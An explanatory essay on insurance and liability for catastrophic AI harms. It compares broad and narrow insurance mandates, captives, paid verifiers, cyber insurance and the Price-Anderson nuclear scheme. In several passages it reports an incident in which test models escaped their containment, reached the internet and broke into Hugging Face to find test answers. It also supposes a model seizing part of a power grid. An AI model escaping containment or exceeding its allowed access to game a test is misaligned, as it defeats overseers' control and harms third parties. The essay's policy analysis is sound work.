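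For a start-up with $500 million, a $2 billion policy would raise the amount at stake fivefold, from $0.5 billion to $2.5 billion. The mandate is therefore a substantial remedy for small judgment-proof developers but a very weak one for very large companies.

The case for insuring the largest developers has to rest on other failings that Trout describes. Insurers have long experience with rare disasters and are not competing to build the most powerful model. A $2 billion loss could also threaten an insurer's survival, even though it would be a tiny fraction of the disaster's total damage. Insurance regulators, like bank regulators, intervene more as a company's capital falls, and can eventually take control of it. An insurer might therefore work harder to avoid the loss than the average saving of $2 million suggests.

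### A broad mandate and a narrow one

Trout compares two ways of making insurance compulsory:

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms | A wide range, many of them small and frequent | Named catastrophes |
| Policy limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Many, probably including catastrophes | None for infrastructure failure, weapons of mass destruction or systemic failures of AI agents |
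| Who may sell the policy | Any insurer, even one that the developer owns | Highly rated insurers independent of the developer |

Insurers would readily sell policies under the broad mandate. Several would compete for customers and claims data in a new market, which would hold prices down. They would make only a modest effort to assess the risk in advance and would learn from losses instead, which is sensible for chatbot errors but not for catastrophes.

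Insurers would exclude catastrophes if the law allowed it. Otherwise, catastrophic risk would be one item among many in a $100 million policy, and one insurance insider told Trout that an insurer might at best form a working group to study that risk. Businesses would at least learn which AI risks their ordinary policies cover, but Trout expects harm to fall little.

Under the narrow mandate, an insurer with $2 billion at risk on each of a few developers would have to work out how a disaster might unfold before any losses occurred. It would have few enough customers to examine each one closely. Insurance insiders told Trout that policies above about $100 million already get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention.

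Trout wants the law to name the catastrophes because insurers have coped better with risks they knew they were covering. Life insurers plan for epidemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well. But business interruption insurers took heavy losses, and many of them had believed their policies excluded pandemics. Trout also wants the mandate to require insurers to search regularly for new threats.

The obstacle to the narrow mandate is the limited supply of insurance. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that a few might sell cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, at an annual premium of 6–10% of the policy limit, or $18–30 million for a $300 million policy. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05–0.5% of the limit. Trout expects nobody to sell cover much above $500 million.

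Trout notes that insurers usually aim to pay out 40–60% of their premiums in claims, so an annual premium of 8% of the limit would mean that the insurer expected to pay the full limit about once every 21 to 31 years. But part of the premium is a charge for uncertainty about the risk. The estimates come from conversations, so they are a rough guide to what insurers would do if a law required developers to buy insurance.

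Trout therefore proposes a mandate at least four times the amount at which supply starts to fail. To fill the gap, Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. If they did not, the government could force insurance companies to offer cover through a joint underwriting association, a shared pool for risks that the ordinary market refuses. Trout expects the association to charge much more than a mutual and to do somewhat less to prevent losses.

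Either body would probably be the only seller, so developers could not shop around for a lenient insurer. But a monopoly has a drawback if liability depends on negligence, which courts judge largely by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. If the insurer's research raised the industry's standards, more of its own policyholders might fall short and owe damages. Trout concludes that strict liability suits compulsory insurance better, because an insurer that must pay for harm whether or not anyone was careless gains from preventing it.

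A sole insurer could also halt a developer's work by refusing cover or charging more than the developer could pay. Trout says it would be a "pyrrhic victory" to halt AI development because nobody will insure it. Weil, whose essay for AI Frontiers also supports compulsory insurance, argues that the system is working if a developer must slow down because it cannot afford the premium for its practices. That is right if the premium is high because the practices are dangerous, but a premium that is high because insurers know too little would also stop a careful developer.

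### Why a captive defeats the purpose

A captive is an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their cyber and platform-liability risks since the 2010s, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by Gregory Allen. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly also considered them. Trout expects the largest developers to use captives to meet any insurance requirement if this is legal.

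Suppose the developer with $50 billion puts $2 billion of it into a captive, which then issues the required policy. The developer can now show proof of insurance, but a disaster would still cost it the same $50 billion. Allen calls a captive "a balance sheet partition". No outsider has put up money, so none has gained a reason to inspect the developer, and the captive's managers answer to the company they are supposed to restrain.

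An ordinary insurer also needs a good credit rating to win customers, which discourages it from taking on too much risk. A captive's only customer is its parent company. If the parent wants it to take on more risk than the market thinks wise, Trout expects it to agree and accept the lower rating.

A captive could still help victims, who could count on at least the $2 billion if the law kept other creditors away from it. This would work like a small capital requirement, with the same advantages and weaknesses. Captives also often pass part of their risk to reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. A reinsurer that took on $1.5 billion of the risk would have its own reason to examine the developer, so a law could accept a captive's policy to the extent that independent reinsurers covered its risk.

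Trout would ban pure captives, which insure only their parent company. One reason is competition, since smaller developers without captives would otherwise face high market prices or go without cover. The ban would also send the largest developers to outside insurers, which would benefit the industry Trout works in. The argument about whose money is at risk doesn't depend on that interest.

### Insurers against verifiers that developers pay

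Several bills would have governments license private verifiers to check whether developers meet safety goals. Developers would usually choose and pay their own verifiers. Weil argues that verifiers would compete by being lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities could shop around for a good rating. A government could withdraw the licences of lenient verifiers, but identifying them would require the technical expertise it was relying on verifiers to provide.

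An insurer that misjudges a developer's risk either charges too little and loses money on claims, or charges too much and loses the customer. Its money is at risk for as long as the policy runs, so it has a reason to keep monitoring the developer. It could employ the same experts a verifier would, or pay an independent firm to do the evaluation. That firm would then answer to an insurer that loses money when the evaluation is wrong. Under Weil's plan, the government would only have to set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims and treated customers properly.

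Critics of insurance say that AI changes too quickly for anyone to write a policy on it. Weil replies that policies would last a year and cover the developer as a whole, not one model. Insurers that cover workplace injuries already do something similar when they set a premium from the employer's estimated payroll and correct it at the end of the year. An AI developer's existing policy would cover ordinary model updates, but the insurer would reassess the developer after a major change, such as a new frontier training run, a decision to release a model's weights publicly, or the discovery that a model has abilities the insurer had not evaluated.

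The insurer would need to approve the conditions for dangerous tests before they begin. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of some of its models with their safeguards switched off. According to CSIS, the models found a previously unknown flaw in the system that confined them, reached the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face in search of the test answers. An assessment triggered only by a model's release would have come too late.

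The release of a model's weights is harder for an insurer to manage, because raising the premium the next year cannot recall them. Harm from the model may also appear years later. If a policy covers only claims made during its term, later claims would not be covered if the next insurer refused to take on the old risk. A policy that covers any harmful event during its term, whenever victims claim, avoids this gap but can leave the insurer exposed for decades. Trout gives the example of asbestos, where exposure in the 1950s and 1960s led to very costly lawsuits long afterwards.

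Allen's CSIS report defends licensed verifiers against Weil's criticism. Allen argues that the rating agencies had no supervisor, while verifiers would need a public licence. State bills also forbid a verifier's staff to own shares in or work for the companies they check. An insurer that relied on a verifier's findings would still have its own money at risk, so both the verifier and the insurer could scrutinise the developer. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the verifier model, paid for the report.

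The conflict that concerns Weil comes from the verifier's fee, so a ban on owning shares does not remove it. A strict verifier may still lose a customer. Allen's argument for combining the two is better, and Weil's plan already allows an insurer to hire an outside evaluator. The important choice is who appoints the evaluator. One appointed by the insurer has little to gain by flattering the developer, but if the developer makes the appointment, the check depends on whether the insurer has enough at stake to question the result.

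Compulsory insurance may not make insurers effective supervisors of the risk of extreme disasters. A $500 million policy costs the insurer $500 million whether the total damage is $1 billion or $500 billion, so the insurer has no financial reason to care about the difference. Weil accepts that for such risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums do not reflect.

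Weil also expects precautions against ordinary losses to protect against catastrophes. The Hugging Face break-in involved weak safeguards and failed containment, and Weil argues that the worst scenarios would involve the same failures. The argument is plausible for theft and escape, because small incidents can give a warning before large ones. It is less convincing for biological weapons, where an insurer's first claim might be for the catastrophe itself.

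### What happened in cyber insurance

Cyber insurance has already given insurers a chance to supervise a fast-changing digital risk. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. According to Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, officials and companies hoped that insurers would learn from claims which defences worked, offer discounts to customers who adopted them, and update their requirements every year, much faster than the government could. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that it did little to make computer systems more secure.

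Cyber insurers lacked data from the start. Companies had to report thefts of personal information, but they could keep most other attacks secret, and usually did. Attackers also changed their methods, so one year's losses were a poor guide to the next. Insurers failed to foresee a huge rise in 2019 and 2020 in claims for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until someone pays. They then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums, according to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025).

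Most insurers also relied on questionnaires instead of inspecting their customers' systems. A form might ask whether a company used encryption or multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. A company could truthfully answer yes even if it had set up its encryption badly or left some old accounts without the extra check. Closer inspection cost money and annoyed customers, and brokers pressed insurers to limit it.

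Insurers could not tell which customers were secure, so they mostly set prices by revenue and industry. A company that improved its security therefore paid about the same as one that did not. The insurer in the earlier example had the same problem because it could not observe the precaution.

Insurers could not always learn which defences worked, even from their own claims, because the lawyers they supplied to manage the response to an attack sometimes kept the findings out of the records in case someone sued. Doing so could reduce what the policyholder owed without making another attack less likely. Some insurers also paid ransoms on their customers' behalf, and the CSIS report notes the argument that these payments helped to finance more attacks.

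Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same problems with AI. Companies need not report most incidents, few insurers employ people who can assess a model, and experts do not agree on which safeguards work. Thousands of businesses also depend on a handful of models, so one fault could hit many policyholders at once. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for risks that produce plenty of visible data, such as self-driving car crashes. For other risks, they favor laws that require incident reports, audits and tests over waiting for insurers to act.

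Allen draws a different lesson from the same history, arguing in the CSIS report that cyber insurers failed as supervisors because they lacked independent verification, shared incident data and common standards, and that governments should create all three for AI. The recommendation for independent verification suits the report's sponsor, but the one for shared incident data has support from Schwarcz and Wolff, who want incident reporting to be compulsory.

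### How well the replies hold up

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, answers Schwarcz and Wolff. Cyber insurers have recently begun to scan their customers' systems continuously, often with help from cloud companies, instead of relying only on annual forms. They have also agreed on some basic requirements, including multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also links the spread of multi-factor authentication to insurers' worries. However, these improvements took about two decades, and someone still has to check that customers follow the requirements.

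Trout argues that AI is in one way easier to assess than nuclear power was, because testers can try to make a live model fail at little cost. Such testing helps with publicly available models, but it would not have revealed the weak containment that let OpenAI's models reach Hugging Face during an internal test. CSIS cites a finding by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that restricted access to frontier models leaves insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". An insurance mandate would therefore have to give the insurer a right to examine unreleased models and the systems that contain them.

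Trout also cites the profits of cyber insurers as evidence that they can price a changing risk. Trout reports that in 2017 the WannaCry attack cost insurers about $60 million and NotPetya about $3 billion, yet claims that year came to only 32.4% of premiums. Trout attributes the much higher losses of 2020 and 2021 largely to the pandemic, because insurers had not anticipated the move to less secure home working. But the pandemic cannot explain the ransomware claims that Schwarcz and Wolff date to 2019. Profits also show only that insurers charged enough overall, and Trout concedes that they are weak evidence of how accurately insurers priced each customer's risk.

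Trout argues that even if insurers can't judge individual developers, a crude premium will rise as a company expands, which should discourage reckless growth. The effect would probably be weak. At 10% of the limit, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, or about 0.33% of revenue for a developer with $60 billion in annual revenue. Trout says the major developers could afford their premiums, and a cost they can easily afford is unlikely to slow a race for a market that Trout thinks could be worth trillions. A premium based on revenue, like a capital rule based on revenue, would also not rise in response to a dangerous model that is not yet on sale.

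Weil responds differently to the lack of data, arguing that insurers need only a price at which they are willing to take the risk, not the exact probability of a disaster. They insured satellite launches before satellites had any record of losses. For AI, they could look at training compute, safety test results and how widely a developer's models are used. They would charge more where the risk was unclear, so a developer could save money by being more open.

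Test results would be a better basis for premiums than revenue and industry, but insurers may not require testing. Cyber insurers had their own money at risk and still settled for questionnaires when closer inspection might have driven customers away. Developers could shop for an undemanding insurer much as they could for an undemanding verifier. Weil accepts that bearing the risk is not enough to make an insurer a good judge of it.

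The size of the policies is a better reason to expect a different result. A cyber policy with a $1 million limit and a premium of 0.5% brings in $5,000 a year, which would not pay for a serious technical audit. A $2 billion policy at 8% would bring in $160 million a year, and the insurer could spend a twentieth of that, $8 million, on inspecting one developer. Schwarcz and Wolff's objection therefore weakens the case for Trout's broad mandate much more than the case for the narrow one. A sole insurer could also ask awkward questions without fear of losing customers.

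Spending more on inspection would not show which safeguards work. An insurer with expert staff and full access could discover that a developer had left a test network connected to the internet, but it might not be able to tell whether a new training method had made a model trustworthy, because the developer itself might not know. Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge that government inspectors would face the same difficulty.

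Larger policies also would not stop insurers from using lawyers to hide bad practice. Trout agrees that this happened in cyber insurance and thinks the only real remedy is to change the law, combining disclosure rules with liability for catastrophes regardless of fault. If a developer must pay in any case, its insurer gains less by hiding evidence of negligence.

### Paying twice for the same injury

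Strict liability can make insurance more expensive. Many people already have health insurance that pays for their injuries. If a developer's liability policy covers the same injuries, people pay for cover twice, through their own premiums and through the higher prices the developer charges. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that broad strict liability could therefore leave the people it is meant to protect worse off, because even if it made AI safer, the benefit might be smaller than the extra cost of insurance.

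If strict liability moved $100 million a year of medical bills from health insurers to AI companies, the lawsuits and claims might cost another $100 million, based on Shavell's dollar-for-dollar estimate. The rule would then have to prevent roughly that much harm each year to be worthwhile.

In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue nevertheless favours making AI companies pay for physical injuries regardless of fault. Health and disability insurers do not adjust their premiums for a customer's use of AI products, so a customer who uses a risky product pays no more for insurance than one who avoids it. Duplicate cover may then be worth its cost, because it makes a company that can improve the product's safety pay for the injuries.

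Geistfeld's objection is strongest against a broad mandate that covers many everyday injuries. A narrow mandate would produce few claims, and some of the largest might be for business losses, which health insurance does not cover. Companies may have their own cover for these losses, but insurers are starting to withdraw it. More than 60 American insurance groups have filed to exclude AI from business policies, according to CSIS. Where these exclusions apply, a developer's policy would duplicate less existing cover.

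## How the Price-Anderson system covers nuclear accidents

The Price-Anderson Act is a working model for Trout's narrow mandate. Since 1957 it has required the operators of American nuclear plants to insure against accidents that harm the public, and one pool of insurers sells the cover. The system could pay victims of a disaster about $16 billion, but private insurers would provide only $500 million of this. Reactor owners have promised to pay the rest once an accident has happened.

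### Why Congress passed the Act

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies, but utilities did not want to build reactors without insurance against a major accident. Their suppliers worried too, because victims of a meltdown might sue the maker of a faulty valve. Both groups told Congress they would probably stay out unless the law limited their liability. This history comes from *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald et al., 2021), a report to Congress prepared for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors. Insurers supplied much of the report's material on insurance.

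Insurers had no record of reactor accidents to learn from and few reactors over which to spread the risk, so they formed a pool in which each company would pay only a share of the losses from an accident. The pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), offered $60 million of cover. The most any other American industry had been able to buy was $15 million. Congress promised that the government would pay the next $500 million, and capped the combined liability for any one accident at $560 million.

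In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's money with the industry's. If an accident at any plant cost more than the operator's insurance covered, reactor owners would have to pay up to $5 million per large reactor. By 1982 there were 80 such reactors, so owners could owe up to $400 million in total. Together with $160 million of private insurance, this reached the $560 million cap, and the government's share fell to zero. Congress raised the payment to $63 million per reactor in 1988, and it has since risen with inflation.

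Despite six decades of experience, private insurers offered less coverage in real terms in 2019 than in 1957. They offered $60 million in 1957, worth about $546 million in 2019 money, and $450 million in 2019. Total coverage grew because reactor owners had to help pay for one another's accidents.

### One accident, layer by layer

Suppose an accident at a plant with one reactor does $20 billion of harm to the public.

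The operator's own liability insurance pays first. The law requires operators of large reactors to buy as much of it as private insurers will sell on reasonable terms, so the amount depends on the insurance market rather than on how much harm a reactor could do. The required amount has been $500 million since January 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society, a professional body.

The owners of all the reactors in the scheme then owe a retrospective premium, a payment that falls due only after an accident. The limit is about $158 million per reactor. The NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* counts 95 reactors: 94 that are operating and one closed unit, at San Onofre, that still takes part. The second layer is therefore worth

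95 × $158 million = $15.0 billion.

If that is not enough, each owner owes a surcharge of up to 5%, or $7.9 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the total at $16.3 billion, which is the limit of the industry's liability.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's policy | ANI's members and reinsurers | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
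| Retrospective premiums | Owners of all 95 reactors | $15.0 billion | $15.5 billion |
| 5% surcharge | The same owners | $0.75 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Above the limit | Nobody, unless Congress acts | $3.7 billion | $20 billion |

Owners would pay less for a smaller accident. If it caused $3 billion in harm, the policy would pay $500 million and the owners would pay the rest, about $26 million per reactor.

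The second layer has no fund behind it, only reactor owners' promises to pay. To protect owners' finances, the law limits payments to $24.7 million per reactor per year, or about $2.3 billion a year in all, so the full sum would take nearly seven years to collect. If some owners defaulted, ANI would advance up to $30 million for one accident, less than a fifth of the full amount owed for a single reactor, and then recover it.

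The total also depends on how many reactors remain. The United States had 110 in 1996 and 94 in 2020. The NRC usually lets closed reactors leave the scheme, and each departure shrinks the second layer by $158 million at today's rate.

Victims would depend on Congress for the last $3.7 billion. The president would have to send Congress an estimate of the damage, a compensation plan and suggested sources of funding. The Act sets "full and prompt compensation" as the goal but does not specify who would pay.

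In 2024 Congress extended the Price-Anderson Act by 40 years, to the end of 2065. The expiry date affects only new reactors, because reactors already covered stay covered for as long as they operate.

### Who is liable and what victims must prove

Under the American system, a supplier or contractor can still be legally at fault for a nuclear accident, but the operator's insurance covers anyone who may be liable, except the federal government. Trout describes the operator as the only party liable, and the result is almost the same. This arrangement, which lawyers call channelling, lets victims bring their claims to the operator without first working out which company caused the accident. It also helps insurers. If every supplier needed its own nuclear policy, insurers would have to divide a limited amount of cover among many companies, and one accident could trigger dozens of policies.

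If the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the operator and its insurers give up most of their legal defences. The declaration means that a substantial amount of radiation has left the site and has done, or will probably do, substantial damage. Victims then have to prove only that they suffered a loss and that the release caused it, which amounts to strict liability. They have three years to sue after discovering the injury and its cause, even if a cancer appears decades after the accident.

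After a less serious accident, the operator can contest the claim. Most federal courts then consider whether the operator exposed people to more radiation than federal rules allow, so liability is less strict than summaries of the Act often suggest. Courts have generally refused claims for distress without physical injury. The Act covers the costs of a precautionary evacuation, even if no radiation escapes.

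A single federal court can hear all the claims from one accident. Congress made this change in 1988, after the Three Mile Island accident had led to more than 150 cases in various courts. If claims look likely to exceed the limit, no more than 15% of the money can be paid until the court approves a plan for dividing it. The plan must set aside money for illnesses that have not yet appeared.

Ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so a family near a plant cannot claim on its home insurance. Geistfeld's concern about paying twice for the same coverage therefore applies less to nuclear accidents.

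### How American Nuclear Insurers rates and inspects plants

ANI is an association of insurance companies that share its premiums and losses. In 2019 it had 23 members, which together kept 66% of the risk on each policy. Another 27% went to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the utilities, and foreign reinsurers took the rest. In 1998 the members kept only 31%, which suggests that insurers have become more comfortable with the risk.

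There have been too few accidents to calculate from, so ANI's underwriters rely on judgement. They consider a reactor's type, size, containment and location. Size and location usually matter most, because a large reactor near a city could do the most damage. They also compare each plant's operating history with those of other plants, and add a charge or a credit.

The engineers' findings can add a surcharge to the premium through what Trout calls an "engineering rating factor". ANI also sends operators its inspection reports and recommendations. But insurers inspect most closely for the losses they expect to pay. *Role of American Nuclear Insurers in Reducing Occupational Radiation Exposure* (1980) explains that claims over workers' routine exposure were an increasingly realistic source of loss, and that ANI's engineers inspected plants to protect the pool's assets.

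The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.22% of the $500 million limit, compared with the 6–10% that Trout expects for AI catastrophes. A premium this low pays for little supervision. About three-quarters of it goes into a reserve for claims. The remaining quarter, roughly $275,000 a year, has to cover engineers, administration, taxes, brokers and profit, although insurers also keep the income from investing the reserve.

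After ten years, ANI refunds any of the reserve that the industry's claims have not used up. In 2018 it refunded $53 million, or 92% of the reserve premiums from 2008. The refund gives every operator a reason to want fewer claims across the industry, but it only slightly rewards a plant's own efforts to prevent them, because careless plants share in the same refund.

There is some evidence that the insurers judged the overall risk well. Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in every 400 years of reactor operation. A government-commissioned report had estimated once in every 20,000 years of operation. According to Trout, a 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. But premiums also have to cover expenses and profit, so they are a rough guide to what insurers believed.

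### What Three Mile Island tested

The largest nuclear accident in the United States happened in March 1979, when part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped, and investigators detected no health effects among workers or the public.

The insurers opened a claims office within 24 hours after the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children near the plant to leave. Adjusters advanced these families money for food and lodging and asked them to return what they did not spend. Some families returned money, several thousand dollars in all. The insurers also paid lost wages to more than 600 individuals and families, and later settled a class action over residents' economic losses.

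The lawsuits went much more slowly, and the last one ended in 2003. By then the insurers had spent about $71 million, of which $42 million was compensation and $29 million was legal and other expenses.

The whole bill was about half of the $140 million of private insurance then available, so the accident showed that the first layer could handle an evacuation and modest economic losses. Owners of other reactors didn't have to pay anything, so the accident did not test the retrospective premium, and no accident since has tested it either. Nobody knows whether 95 payments would arrive on time if a disaster also frightened lenders, closed other reactors and cut their owners' income.

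The Act did not cover most of the accident's cost. Cleaning up the plant took about 12 years and cost $973 million, nearly 14 times what the liability insurers spent. The NRC afterwards required operators to carry separate insurance for stabilising and decontaminating their own sites. Operators buy this insurance from NEIL, and the required minimum is now $1.06 billion.

### Is the liability cap a subsidy?

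Critics call the cap a hidden subsidy, because operators do not have to insure against the worst accidents or pay for all the harm they cause. The Supreme Court upheld the cap as constitutional in 1978, finding it a rational way to encourage private nuclear power, but the ruling left open how much the cap was worth to the industry.

One way to measure the subsidy is the average harm per reactor that the cap leaves unpaid each year. If an accident has a yearly probability p and costs H, and the liability limit is L, this is

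p × (H − L).

Arceneaux and colleagues list the costliest accident that operators projected at several plants when they applied to renew their licences. The table sets three of these accidents against today's limit of $16.3 billion, and adds one with more pessimistic assumptions:

| Accident | Cost to outsiders | Yearly chance | Unpaid harm per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine Mile Point 1, rural | $6 billion | 1 in 324,000 | $0 |
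| Indian Point 2, urban | $42 billion | 1 in 1.5 million | $17,000 |
| Fermi 2, urban | $57 billion | 1 in 139,000 | $290,000 |
| Pessimistic case | $200 billion | 1 in 10,000 | $18 million |

The pessimistic case uses roughly the cost that Arceneaux and colleagues give for the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, with a probability chosen for illustration. The result is about a thousand times the Indian Point figure. Estimates of the subsidy can differ this widely because they depend on the chance of an event that has never happened in the United States and on how many of its consequences the analyst counts.

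They also depend on what "subsidy" means. An operator without a cap might have to buy much more insurance, and insurers charge for uncertainty as well as expected losses. Even at a tenth of ANI's present rate, cover for the $40.5 billion above the limit at Fermi would cost about $9 million a year, about 30 times the expected harm in the table. Horst's doctoral dissertation, *The Economics of Nuclear Power*, aims to correct earlier work on the subsidy's size and definition.

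It is also hard to know what would happen without the Act. If a utility with $10 billion in assets and no insurance caused the $20 billion accident, it would go bankrupt and its victims could collect at most $10 billion. Under Price-Anderson, the victims could collect $16.3 billion because the owners of other reactors must contribute, and the utility might survive because its liability is capped.

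Critics could reply that Congress might keep the shared payments and drop the cap. Insurers say they are willing to offer so much cover because of the cap, and the nuclear industry still regards it as a condition for building any new reactor. Both have an interest in keeping the cap, but utilities and their suppliers did hesitate over nuclear power in the 1950s, before the cap existed.

Supporters also argue that the Act pays victims faster and more reliably than ordinary lawsuits would. The record supports this for emergency payments and the first $500 million, but less so for contested claims. By the end of 2018 ANI had spent about $522 million on 243 alleged incidents, including roughly $371 million on investigating and fighting claims. ANI says this money was well spent because most of the large class actions had no legal basis. But legal costs normally reduce the cover left for compensation,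 and a disaster would bring far more claims.

### Did the insurers make plants safer?

Liability gives a nuclear operator little reason to prevent a catastrophe. In the $20 billion accident, the owner of the damaged reactor would pay $166 million, less than 1% of the public's losses. It would also lose the reactor, which is probably the stronger deterrent. The owners of the other 94 reactors would pay $15.6 billion between them, so they have good reason to care how other operators run their plants.

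After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced plant staff to inspect other companies' reactors. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's influence to harsh but private reviews and the involvement of chief executives. Trout reports that INPO once got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by taking its unheeded warnings to the company's board and the NRC.

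Devanney, a blogger critical of the NRC's inspectors, argues that INPO exists because Price-Anderson made plant owners insure one another. This is doubtful as a full explanation, because owners had shared liability since 1975 but did not create INPO until 1979, when each reactor's share was still only $5 million. A utility had much more to lose if another accident turned the public against nuclear power or brought stricter regulation. The argument is stronger now that the share is $158 million.

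American reactors became much more reliable, running about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% by the late 2000s. But operating time is an indirect measure of safety, and the NRC, INPO and the insurers were all inspecting the same plants.

Trout reports that ANI's engineering ratings correlate with the NRC's reports and with INPO's usually private safety index. This suggests that insurers can recognise a badly run plant, but it does not show that their inspections or surcharges improved one. Because ANI considers a plant's regulatory record when it sets the premium, some of the correlation may be automatic. *Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power* (Gudgel, 2023) studies the effect of insurance on safety through the history of the Act and its renewals. Such a history can show what insurers asked for, but it is hard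 to tell from it what operators would have done without them.

After the Fukushima accident, the regulator rather than the insurer forced American nuclear plants to make changes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered plants with similar reactors to install more reliable vents, and required every plant to monitor the water level in its spent fuel pools. American Nuclear Insurers followed events closely and briefed its members, but did not change its premiums.

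Insurers may have had more influence by supporting INPO. NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO, so a utility that left INPO would also lose its main source of insurance for its own plant. To isolate the effect of ANI's inspections, researchers would need to compare plants with similar NRC and INPO records and see whether those that received a surcharge then improved faster than the rest.

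## Shared liability and mutual insurance among AI developers

Most of the money in the nuclear scheme would come from reactor owners who have promised to pay for one another's accidents. Four proposals adapt parts of that scheme to frontier AI. They differ on how much of the damage from one developer's disaster the others should pay for, and on whether the others should pay in advance or afterwards.

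### Liability for a Critical AI Occurrence

Trout's 2024 proposal borrows the nuclear rules on who is liable. They would apply to harm from a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that causes catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define these events by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid). Because near misses count, if a model took over part of a power grid and engineers stopped it after a ten-minute blackout, the few people it harmed could sue under these rules.

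The developer would be strictly liable, although it could argue that a claimant had wrongfully caused the accident or had failed to limit the damage. Its liability would be exclusive, much like a nuclear operator's, so victims could not sue the businesses that used the model or supplied parts of it.

Trout would also cap the developer's liability. Even with the cap, victims would receive more than they do now if the law set it well above the developer's own assets and required the developer to insure up to that amount. Trout argues that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful. That may still be the right result if the remaining risk outweighs the benefit.

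The Future of Life Institute's model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), also proposes strict liability, because no single victim or downstream company could absorb or insure against catastrophic harm.

Under Trout's plan, a pool of insurers would pay for the disaster, and other developers would owe nothing unless they chose to insure one another. The plan's weakness is that, by Trout's later estimate, nobody would sell much more than $500 million of cover, or 0.25% of $200 billion. The other proposals would raise more by charging the rest of the AI industry.

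### Making rivals pay what one developer cannot

When an insurance company fails in the United States, a state guaranty association collects money from other insurers to pay the claims of the failed company's customers. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a similar rule for AI. If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest.

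Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was. Friedman suggests estimating that risk with a formula based on the developer's training compute, the number of parameters in its models (the values that training adjusts) and its AI revenue. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, also uses formulas to set what each bank contributes.

The simplest version would make the responsible developer spend everything it has before the others pay anything, so it would have as much to lose as it does today. But Friedman worries that bankruptcy might close a company on the verge of a safety breakthrough, or hand its staff and technology to a less scrupulous owner. The others could instead start paying once damages passed a fixed sum or a percentage of what the developer could afford, or when an official decided they should. Their payments could be loans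 that the rescued developer must repay.

*Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman, 2025) describes the race between developers as a prisoner's dilemma. All of them might prefer to put safety first, but each fears that the others would overtake it if it did. If a rival's disaster also cost them money, developers would have a reason to monitor one another and to share tools that make models safer.

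The rule would depend on ordinary liability law, because the other developers would owe nothing until someone established that the first developer was liable. It could also be added to an insurance requirement, in which case the insurer would pay before the other developers did.

### An insurer that developers own

Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, want frontier developers to form a mutual insurer. It would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool money for safety research. They think courts are too slow and ill-equipped to do this job, since most cases end in a settlement drafted by lawyers rather than in an expert investigation.

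Kvist, Dattani and Trout all work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which has its own safety standard for AI agents and could benefit if a mutual adopted similar requirements. Fortune (2025) reports that Kvist was an early employee of Anthropic and that Dattani was chief operating officer of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Trout completed the research behind the narrow insurance mandate before joining AIUC, which did not fund it.

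*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, explains that the voluntary investigations after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face produced useful lessons but left important questions unanswered. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. A mutual's policies could give it the right to investigate incidents, and it could refuse to renew cover for a member that obstructed an investigation.

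Members of a mutual pay premiums in advance, and many mutuals can also demand more money after a large loss. A fund built from premiums grows slowly. If five developers each paid $200 million a year, they would take ten years to collect $10 billion, before claims, expenses or investment income. Demands after a loss could raise more, but only from members that could still pay.

### Layers of cover and a forced alternative

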